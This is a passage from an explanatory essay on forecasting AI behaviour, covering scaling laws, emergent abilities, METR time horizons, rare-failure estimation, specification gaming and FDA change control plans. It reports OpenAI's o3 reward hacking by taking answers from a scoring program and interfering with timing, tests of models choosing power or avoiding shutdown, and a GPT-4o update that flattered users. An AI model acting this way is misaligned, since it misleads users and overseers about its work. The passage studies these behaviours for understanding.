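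Finding such an assumption inside a large network is much harder than stating it. A persona vector can indicate that a model tends towards malicious answers, but it doesn't show what effect the model predicts a drug will have. Even a complete world model would describe only what the system predicts will happen. Researchers could use it to predict the system's choice for a given patient, but they would need medical evidence to predict how the patient will respond and so what the system will have to deal with next.

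## Forecasting averages, trends and rare failures

People who can't predict a machine's next output can often predict its average performance, because many small surprises partly cancel out. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 per cent of history questions correctly, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones. If its mistakes are independent, then 95 per cent of the time it will get between about 72 and 88 right out of 100, or between about 7,920 and 8,080 out of 10,000. The typical error in forecasting the proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true proportion and n is the number of questions, so a hundred times as many questions makes the forecast ten times as precise. An average, such as Waymo's crash rate, may be easy to forecast even where Latour is right that inputs are a poor guide to a single output.

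*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) says that in economies, ecosystems and other systems with many interacting parts, researchers can find statistical laws for how a system responds to stimuli in general, but can't predict exactly how strongly it will respond to a particular one. Averaging helps less when the errors share a cause. If 10,000 people ask the same question of a chatbot that is usually right 80% of the time, nearly all of them may get the same wrong answer, so the number of correct answers may be close to zero instead of 8,000.

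### Scaling laws

The most precise forecasts about language models concern their *loss*, which measures how badly they predict text. For each token, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The loss is the average penalty over a large amount of text.

A *scaling law* relates the loss to the resources engineers spend on training. One common form is

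L(C) = E + A × C^(−k)

where L is the loss and C is the amount of computation. E is a floor that no amount of computation can get below, because nobody can predict every word of a text. Engineers choose E, A and k to fit the results of small training runs.

In an invented example, a run that uses 1 unit of computation ends with a loss of 3.5, and a run that uses 100 units ends with 2.5. If the floor is 1.5, the part of the loss above it has halved, from 2 to 1, so A is 2 and k is ln 2 / ln 100, or about 0.15. Another hundredfold increase should halve the excess again, so the forecast for a run of 10,000 units is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. With a floor of 1.0, the same two runs would give a forecast of 1.9, and with no floor, about 1.8. Two runs can't determine the floor, A and k together, so engineers use many small runs.

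The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a well-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Soon after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, the company forecast the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's code that was not in the training data, and the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI also successfully forecast how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation.

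The same report describes a trend that reversed. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise when it was made, even if it turned out badly. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse. GPT-4 did far better, so extending the earlier trend would have given the wrong forecast.

Nguyen counts scaling laws among the few regularities in AI that extend well beyond the conditions in which people found them, since they hold over many orders of magnitude. Another comes from the mathematics of extremely wide networks, which are simpler to analyse than ordinary ones. It lets engineers predict how the best *learning rate*, the size of the adjustments to the weights during training, changes as a network grows. But researchers still have no general way to predict when a network will be reliable or which inputs are too different from its training data. They also can't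 fully predict which tiny changes to an image will make a network misidentify it, and they are still revising even the exact form of the scaling laws.

### From loss to particular tasks

A lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question by picking the option it gives the highest probability. A small model gives the right option 0.30 and the other three 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right option 0.40 but one of the wrong ones 0.45, so it answers incorrectly, even though its loss on the right option is 0.92 rather than 1.20. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect to explain why test scores are hard to forecast. To forecast the score, one must also forecast how the model will distribute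 probability among the wrong options.

Forecasts can still be good on some tests. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2025), Akshita Bhagia and colleagues trained a series of small models with about 1 per cent of the computation used for the larger models they wanted to predict. They forecast the larger models' loss on each test, then converted it into accuracy. On four multiple-choice tests, their forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy for models with 7 and 13 billion weights.

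Other tests are much less regular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho found that only 39 per cent of the tasks they examined followed a simple trend closely, and that apparently harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. This result is compatible with Bhagia's success, because a team can choose tests on which small models already give a clear signal, but a company that wants to know about one ability may not have that choice.

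Results from real work vary just as much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents succeeded without help in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A single average would be a poor forecast of the success rate for any of these three kinds of task.

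### Abilities that appear suddenly

Forecasting is hardest when small models can't do a task at all. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of short sums, for example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at that size.

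Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps in ability seen in larger language models came from how researchers scored the answers. Exact matching, for example, gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they scored GPT-3's sums by how close each answer was to the right one, performance improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

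For example, if a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability q¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of ten | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

A researcher who tests a model on 100 such tasks will probably see no successes if its accuracy per step is 50 or 60 per cent, and may conclude that the model lacks the ability. Two models later, the ability seems to appear suddenly. The researcher would have seen the improvement all along by scoring each step.

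The jump still matters to someone who needs the whole task done, since a bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten goes to the wrong account. But it is easier to forecast from accuracy per step. A forecaster can measure that accuracy in small models, extend the trend, and raise the result to the tenth power for a ten-step task. This estimate is too low if the model notices and corrects its mistakes, and too high if the model always fails at one step. For example, a model that is 99 per cent accurate on nine steps and always fails the other will never finish the task, but its average accuracy of 89 per cent gives an estimated success rate of about 31 per cent.

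Later work suggests that scoring doesn't explain every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tests on which models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even under scores that gave partial credit. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many small models that differed only in their random seed. On some tasks, models of a given size split into those that had learned the task and those that hadn't, and the share that had learned it grew gradually with size. An engineer could therefore forecast what proportion of training runs would succeed, but a company that can afford only one large run still wouldn't know whether that run would succeed.

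Fine-tuning small models on a task can also help researchers predict earlier whether larger models will be able to do it. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning made an ability appear in less capable models than usual. They measured how the point of appearance shifted with the amount of fine-tuning data, and in some cases could use this to predict an ability in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

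### The trend in task length

METR, an American non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability by how long a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled programmers attempt a set of software tasks, and METR records how long each one takes them. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

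P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the *50 per cent time horizon*, the task length at which the model should succeed on half of its attempts. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80 per cent of 2-hour tasks, 50 per cent of 8-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, not the model's working time, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

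In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

A horizon is an average over many tasks and may be a poor guide to any one of them. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who gave every such task a probability of 0.5 would have an average squared error of 0.25. If the model succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, a forecaster who knew which group each task belonged to could reduce the error to about 0.08.

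### How earlier forecasts of the trend did

METR originally estimated, in March 2025, that horizons doubled every seven months. The longest horizon was then about an hour, so 20 months later the trend would have given about 7 hours, roughly a quarter of what METR reported. The comparison is rough because the sets of tasks differ, though when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set in January, most of the new figures lay within the earlier margins of error.

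Some forecasters expected horizons to grow faster than they did. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled thinking it plausible that horizons would reach 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5 had reached just over 2 hours by then. Others expected growth to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure does not yet show one.

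*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) records a forecast and its revision. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about 5 hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, chose 24 hours as her middle estimate, with a range of about 15 to 40. In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, measured about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66. In March she concluded that her forecast had been much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is closer to her January forecast than to her revised one, but she had warned that METR might struggle to build tasks long enough to measure horizons by the end of the year.

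The past record also doesn't show which curve to extend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to an earlier version of the data. The curves fit about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### What the trend leaves out

METR's trend comes largely from software tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found faster progress on three measures of AI ability, but these measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are also easy to check. METR's November tests included harder tasks that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

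On real research tasks at OpenAI that would take a person two to four hours, agents' success rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. Their horizon on this work, meaning the task length at which they succeed half the time, was therefore probably around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates from company data that agents succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

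Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Someone who knows the code may finish much faster, which makes the same task look shorter. Naam estimates this effect at up to tenfold, so it can't account for all of the difference. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI still doubled in seven months, which supports METR's claim of rapid progress, though the rate for ordinary work remains uncertain.

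Even a perfect forecast of a model's abilities would not predict how the model will use them. METR records whether an agent succeeds at a task, so two models that can do a day's programming would have the same time horizon even if one used the skill to repair a bank's software and the other to break into it. METR's reviewers also have to look for runs in which a model scored well by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. Forecasting how often models will do this requires measuring how they behave when they have the opportunity.

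### When no test has failed

Rare behaviour is difficult to test directly. Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 3,000 independent requests and finds no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 0.000998, so the company can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

That bound still allows about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. For a 95 per cent bound of 1 in a million, the company would need about 3 million tests without a failure. Either bound would cover only the version of the chatbot tested and requests like those in the test.

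Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learned more from the same number of requests by estimating each request's *elicitation probability*, the probability that it would produce a bad answer. Recording only whether each answer was bad gives less information. A request that a model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 looks safe in a single trial, yet it is far riskier than one that produces a bad answer once in a billion times. Researchers can calculate the probability of one specific answer directly from the probabilities the model gives its tokens. To cover every harmful answer, they have to sample the model many times, which takes more computation.

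Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues forecast how high the worst one will be as the number of requests, n, grows. They rely on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods, and assume that for large n

−ln p_max(n) = A × n^(−k)

where p_max is the highest elicitation probability one would expect among n requests. This has the same shape as a scaling law without a floor.

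Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. Increasing the number of requests tenfold has reduced the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern holds, it will be about 2.67 for 10,000 requests and 1.78 for 100,000, so the highest probabilities will be about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. The company could then expect one of the 100,000 requests to produce a bad answer about once in 60 attempts, although it had probably never seen a bad answer. In practice, the researchers fit the line to the ten highest values in the test, not to two.

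Researchers tested the method by having a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of the requests and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the values. The new method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, and the simpler one 72 per cent. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a company to release an unsafe model.

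The researchers also tested whether unusual instructions from a business customer would make a model choose an option that gave it more power or kept it from being shut down. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it isn't limited to a set of options.

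A rare failure can also become likely over many requests. If each of 1,000 requests independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when no single request was likely to produce a bad answer.

The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones. This assumption fails when attackers learn from refusals or customers find new uses for the model. The ten highest values may also be unrepresentative. The researchers checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, while popular chatbots receive billions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme value theory to less compute-intensive estimates of each request's risk. Estimates from 30 per cent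 of 7,725 requests gave a reliable forecast for the other 70 per cent. But all 7,725 were rewordings of 309 requests, so the experiment did not test how well the forecast would hold for entirely new ones.

### People and models as forecasters

People can also predict a model's individual answers instead of extrapolating a trend. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan showed people a model's answer to one question and asked whether it would get another right. People judged the model much as they would a person, expecting, for instance, that if it could do hard mathematics it could also do easy arithmetic. Language models often don't follow such patterns. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted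 them too much.

In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They fine-tuned each model on examples of its own behaviour and fine-tuned a second model on the same examples. They then asked both about hypothetical situations, such as what the second letter of the first model's answer to some question would be. On simple tasks, Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model in general, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. Llama apparently had some information about itself that was not in the examples, but it had no such advantage on more complex tasks.

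Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was more grammatical, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. The models had no special training in predicting themselves, which may explain part of the difference from Binder's result.

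In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut (2025) asked models, before each task, how likely they were to complete it. All the models were overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this.

A model's explanations of its answers can help others predict its behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Harry Mayne and colleagues (2026) showed a predictor how a model had answered a question and asked it to forecast the model's answer to a slightly altered version. Adding the model's own explanation closed between 11 and 37 per cent of the gap between the predictor's accuracy without an explanation and perfect accuracy, depending on the model. Explanations by other models helped less, even when those models were stronger. But between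 5 and 15 per cent of the models' self-explanations were badly misleading, and someone who reads a single explanation may not be able to tell whether it is one of these.

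## What designers can and cannot foresee

Most forecasting methods need a finished machine, or at least a smaller version, to study. Designers have to make many decisions before they have either, and they may fail to foresee what the machine will do, what its stated objective will reward, or how people will use it.

The learning thermostat can illustrate all three. Its designer does not know that one copy will heat a flat at four in the morning. Suppose the company then tries to improve the program by rewarding versions whose dials people rarely touch, assuming that comfortable people leave the dial alone. A version that ignored the dial would soon score well, because the household would give up turning it. A landlord might also read the stored settings to find out when a tenant is away. More testing might have warned the designer about the heating, but it would not have shown that landlords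 would want this information.

### Wiener's bottle factory

In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt. The factory behaves exactly as he expected, producing as many bottles as it can. His mistake is choosing an objective based on how many bottles he makes, regardless of how many he sells.

Suppose a bottle costs 10p to make and sells for 15p, and customers buy 6,000 a day. A factory that makes 6,000 bottles a day earns a daily profit of £300. One that makes 10,000 spends £1,000, takes in £900 and adds 4,000 bottles to the warehouse. The objective ranks the second factory higher, although it loses £100 a day. After 180 days the owner has lost £18,000 and has 720,000 unsold bottles.

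Wiener compared such machines to the magic in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. The magic grants exactly what he asked for, but he never thought to add the obvious condition that his son not be harmed. Wiener concluded that if people can't intervene in time, they must be sure they have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

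### A jump that was a fall, and an empty list

Researchers in digital evolution have often met this problem. They have a computer make many random variations on a design, score each one with a *fitness function*, and breed new variations from those with the best scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from the field.

In one experiment, Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible. At first he scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah therefore changed the objective to the greatest height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground, so that a tower that stood still would score nothing.

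The new scores were almost ten times higher, but the best creatures still weren't jumping. Krcah had scored each creature by how high its initially lowest block rose, and he had assumed that this block could rise only if the rest of the creature did too. The best creatures had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and their lowest block was the foot of the pole. Each kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot much higher than any jump would have.

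The other case concerns GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by the same method. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly. The objective was to pass as many tests as possible, and the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed every test because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A test that also checked whether the output contained all the original numbers would have excluded this version. Formal verification would not have excluded it if the researchers had proved only that the output was always in order.

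Lehman and colleagues chose surprising anecdotes from 90 submissions, so their collection doesn't show how often objectives fail in this way. They also warn that hindsight makes the loopholes look more obvious than they were. But a long search is likely to find even a rare loophole, and it will then select the variation that exploits it if that variation scores higher than those that do the task as intended. A designer can therefore expect a powerful search to find some flaw in a careless objective, but can't say which one.

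Correcting the objective usually worked in the end, but not always. Some physicists used a search to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. They corrected their model of the forces, but the next result broke another physical law, and they gave up the collaboration.

### A language model and its scoring program

Language models can exploit objectives too. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR described a test in which OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write a faster version of a calculation. A scoring program compared the model's answer with the correct one and measured the time taken. In one attempt, o3 wrote code that took the correct answer from the scoring program's memory and interfered with the timing. This earned an excellent score without giving the user a faster calculation.

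METR found such behaviour in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a larger set of software tasks. In the first set the model could usually see how the scoring worked, which probably accounts for much of the difference. A designer who knew this could have forecast which tasks were riskier. METR also asked o3 ten times whether a solution of this kind respected the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. The model could therefore describe what the user wanted, so explaining the task more clearly might not have prevented the behaviour.

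### Why people overlook consequences

Even a machine with a well-chosen objective can have effects that its designers did not expect, because people decide what to do with it. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why actions have such effects:

- *Ignorance.* People don't know enough, sometimes because finding out would take longer than they have.
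- *Error.* They may assume, for instance, that what worked before will work again.
- *Immediate interest.* They want one result so much that they do not consider the others.
- *Basic values.* They feel bound to act in a certain way whatever follows. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and thrift, which produced wealth that then weakened the thrift.
- *Self-defeating prediction.* A public forecast changes what people do. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer, and this encouraged them to organise, which helped to prevent it.

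Better forecasting methods would mainly reduce ignorance and error. They would be little help to a company so eager to release a product that nobody asks what else it might do. Merton's last reason resembles the lamp that reads a forecast and does the opposite, but the workers, unlike the lamp, had a reason to prove the forecast wrong.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. He noted that an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. He recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply when they discover they have misjudged them.

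Collingridge's dilemma can apply even to software, which a company can replace overnight, because users may object to the change. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days.

### Scripts that users rewrite

Designers have to imagine the people who will use their products. Akrich developed her idea of a script in *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (1992), using the example of a solar lighting kit that French designers made for African countries. To stop users from damaging the kit by tampering, they gave it non-standard plugs and wires of a fixed length. Users therefore could not fit it to rooms of different sizes, and local electricians could not easily get parts. The designers had in effect imagined a user who would leave the kit alone in a room of the right size.

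In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour (1992) describes a door with a strong spring. People who work in the building learn to go through quickly and keep well apart, while visitors get bloody noses. He also imagines a car that won't start until the driver has fastened the seat belt. The annoyed driver has a mechanic disconnect the sensor. The engineers forecast that nobody would drive this car unbelted, and they were right about how the mechanism worked but didn't consider that a driver could have it disconnected.

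A designer can discover some of these problems by watching people who were not involved in the design. An afternoon of watching visitors would have revealed the problem with the door. The case of the driver who visits a mechanic would take longer to discover, because the driver goes only after becoming annoyed.

### Ihde's designer fallacy

The American philosopher Don Ihde thought that stories about inventors give them too much credit. In *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination* (2008), he criticised the idea that designers can build a technology's purposes and uses into it. The name recalls the "intentional fallacy", a term literary critics use for the mistake of treating an author's intention as the meaning of a text. Among the examples in Ihde's work are the typewriter and the telephone, which early inventors meant as aids for blind people and people who were hard of hearing.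 One can set out the argument as follows:

1. If designers determined how people use a technology, people would use it mainly as its designers intended.
2. People use many technologies mainly in other ways.
3. So, for many technologies, designers do not determine how people use them.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The second premise is harder to assess, because historians have more reason to write about the typewriter than about the kettle, which people have always used to boil water. To find out how often the use of an invention changes, researchers would have to choose inventions to study without knowing what became of them.

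Designers can still influence how a technology is used, even if changes of use are very common. Suppose a company gives 100 households a tablet with a camera and another 100 the same tablet without one. The designers added the camera for family photographs, but 40 households use it to show a rash to a doctor, which the households without the camera can't do. The designers did not intend or foresee this medical use, but their decision to add a camera made it possible. Similarly, office workers used the typewriter for purposes its inventors had not planned, but they still wrote one letter at a time with the keys it had. Ihde argued against the idea that a designer has full control over a passive material, and these examples do not support that idea.

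### Verbeek's proposal

In *Materializing Morality* (2006), the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argued that if artefacts help to shape what people do, designers should try to anticipate that influence and take some responsibility for it. He accepted that they can't fully succeed, because users interpret a product in their own ways and it may have effects that neither designers nor users intended.

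Verbeek gives the example of energy-saving light bulbs, which were so cheap to run that people put them in places they had never lit before, such as gardens. Suppose a household replaces a 60-watt bulb that burns for three hours a day with a 12-watt one. Its daily use falls from 180 watt-hours to 36, the 80 per cent saving that an engineer who considered only the bulb would forecast. If the household then adds two 12-watt garden lamps that burn for ten hours a night, its daily use rises to 276 watt-hours, about 50 per cent more than before the replacement.

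Verbeek suggested that designers imagine a product in use and ask what it will encourage, discourage or make visible. He also suggested that they consult users and others whom the product will affect, then revise the design. This would probably have helped with the garden lamps, since someone might well have said that, at that price, they would leave one on all night. It is less likely to help with uses that depend on later inventions or on people whom nobody thought to consult, and it gives designers no way to know when they have found all the consequences.

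### What designers can do without foreseeing everything

Designers can often prevent harm without predicting the behaviour that would cause it. The simplest way is to limit what the machine can do. If an automated shopping assistant can spend at most £50 a week, its owner may not know what it will buy but can predict that it will not spend £500 in a week. The limit has to be set somewhere the assistant can't change it, such as at the bank.

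Designers can also state the conditions in which a machine may operate. A delivery robot might be allowed only on pavements, in daylight and when there is no ice. Its makers then have fewer situations to test, but someone or something has to detect when the conditions no longer hold, such as when ice forms, or the robot will keep going.

*Staged release* means giving a machine to a few users before giving it to everyone. Suppose it fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses, and its designers don't know this. A trial of 10,000 uses will probably expose the problem and cause one dangerous failure on average. A launch with 10 million uses on the first day would cause about 1,000. Staged release reduces the harm from failures the designers didn't foresee, though it doesn't make them better at foreseeing failures. It works less well if the early users are unlike the later ones, or if the harm takes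 years to appear.

Monitoring after release matters because a machine can adapt to a test. In another story collected by Lehman and colleagues, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever one mutated, he measured its speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Speeds rose anyway, because he had used the same inputs in every test and the surviving organisms stopped copying when they received those inputs. When he varied the inputs, the surviving organisms only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, which gave them a fair chance of passing. He solved the problem by tracking how fast each line of organisms copied in the main population.

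### Approving a change before anyone makes it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to combine several of these methods for medical devices that learn. It traditionally assesses a device once and expects it to stay much the same afterwards, so a significant change normally requires a new application. This suits a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress therefore authorised *predetermined change control plans*, which let a maker get approval for certain changes in advance (Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) gives the history).

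In a plan that follows FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The 2024 version recommends that the plan contain a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker should say how often it expects to make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The agency suggests limiting how far automatic changes may go.

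The 2024 text gives the example of a hypothetical intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan allows the change if false alarms fall significantly and the monitor's *sensitivity*, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within an agreed margin of the original figure.

Suppose the original sensitivity is 90 per cent and the margin is 2 percentage points, so the maker must show that the new version detects at least 88 per cent of emergencies. If it detects 900 of 1,000 in a test, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 88.1 to 91.9 per cent, and it passes. If it detects 90 of 100, the interval widens to about 84 to 96 per cent, and it fails. The plan specifies what the maker must show about the new version's average performance before anyone uses it, but doesn't predict the new weights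 or which patients will set off the alarm.

In the same example, the retrained monitor turns out to be able to predict that a patient will become unstable. The maker can't advertise this new ability without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing it. Changes under a plan must also keep the device within its intended use. If a maker departs from an authorised plan, the FDA may treat the device as illegal to sell.

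Few makers have used the option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for only 43, or 5.4 per cent. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the researchers could not identify why so few makers used them. One possible reason is that a maker has to know which changes it will want, and how to test them, before it has seen the device in use.

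Generative AI, which produces text or images, fits the scheme less well. The FDA had apparently authorised no device that uses it by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 18 August, the FDA asked in a discussion paper how it should regulate such devices (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* points out that a maker may build its device on another company's language model and have no control over when that model changes. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* adds that performance may drift without a distinct change that would trigger a new check.

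The FDA's discussion paper sets no new requirements. For changes after release, the options range from the maker keeping its own records to the FDA approving each change first, and include change control plans (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)). Because nobody can test every question a patient might ask, the agency is also considering competence tests like those for doctors. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists "shadow deployment" among other checks. In shadow deployment, a device typically processes real cases while doctors treat the patients without relying on its answers.

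### Rules of conduct for language models

Companies that make chatbots also write specifications in ordinary language for how the chatbots should behave. They use these documents to guide training and judge the results, but a computer does not execute them line by line as it does a program. A reader can therefore use a specification to predict a model's behaviour only if the text gives a clear answer and training has made the model follow it.

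OpenAI first published its *Model Spec* in 2024 and has revised it several times. It ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the business that built the product, then the user's. Suppose a school sets up a chatbot to give hints but never full solutions, and a pupil asks for a full solution. A reader of the *Model Spec* can predict that the chatbot should offer a hint.

Anthropic took a different approach in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons capable of mass casualties, but it mostly explains values and asks Claude to use judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to spot, but it prefers judgement in most cases because rules can't anticipate every situation. Turing made a similar point about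 rules for human conduct. Anthropic also accepts that the document may be unclear or contradictory in places.

A company can have a rule and still fail to notice when a model breaks it. The *Model Spec* already prohibited flattering users when, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised even bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers. Its standard pre-release tests did not measure flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because other results looked good.

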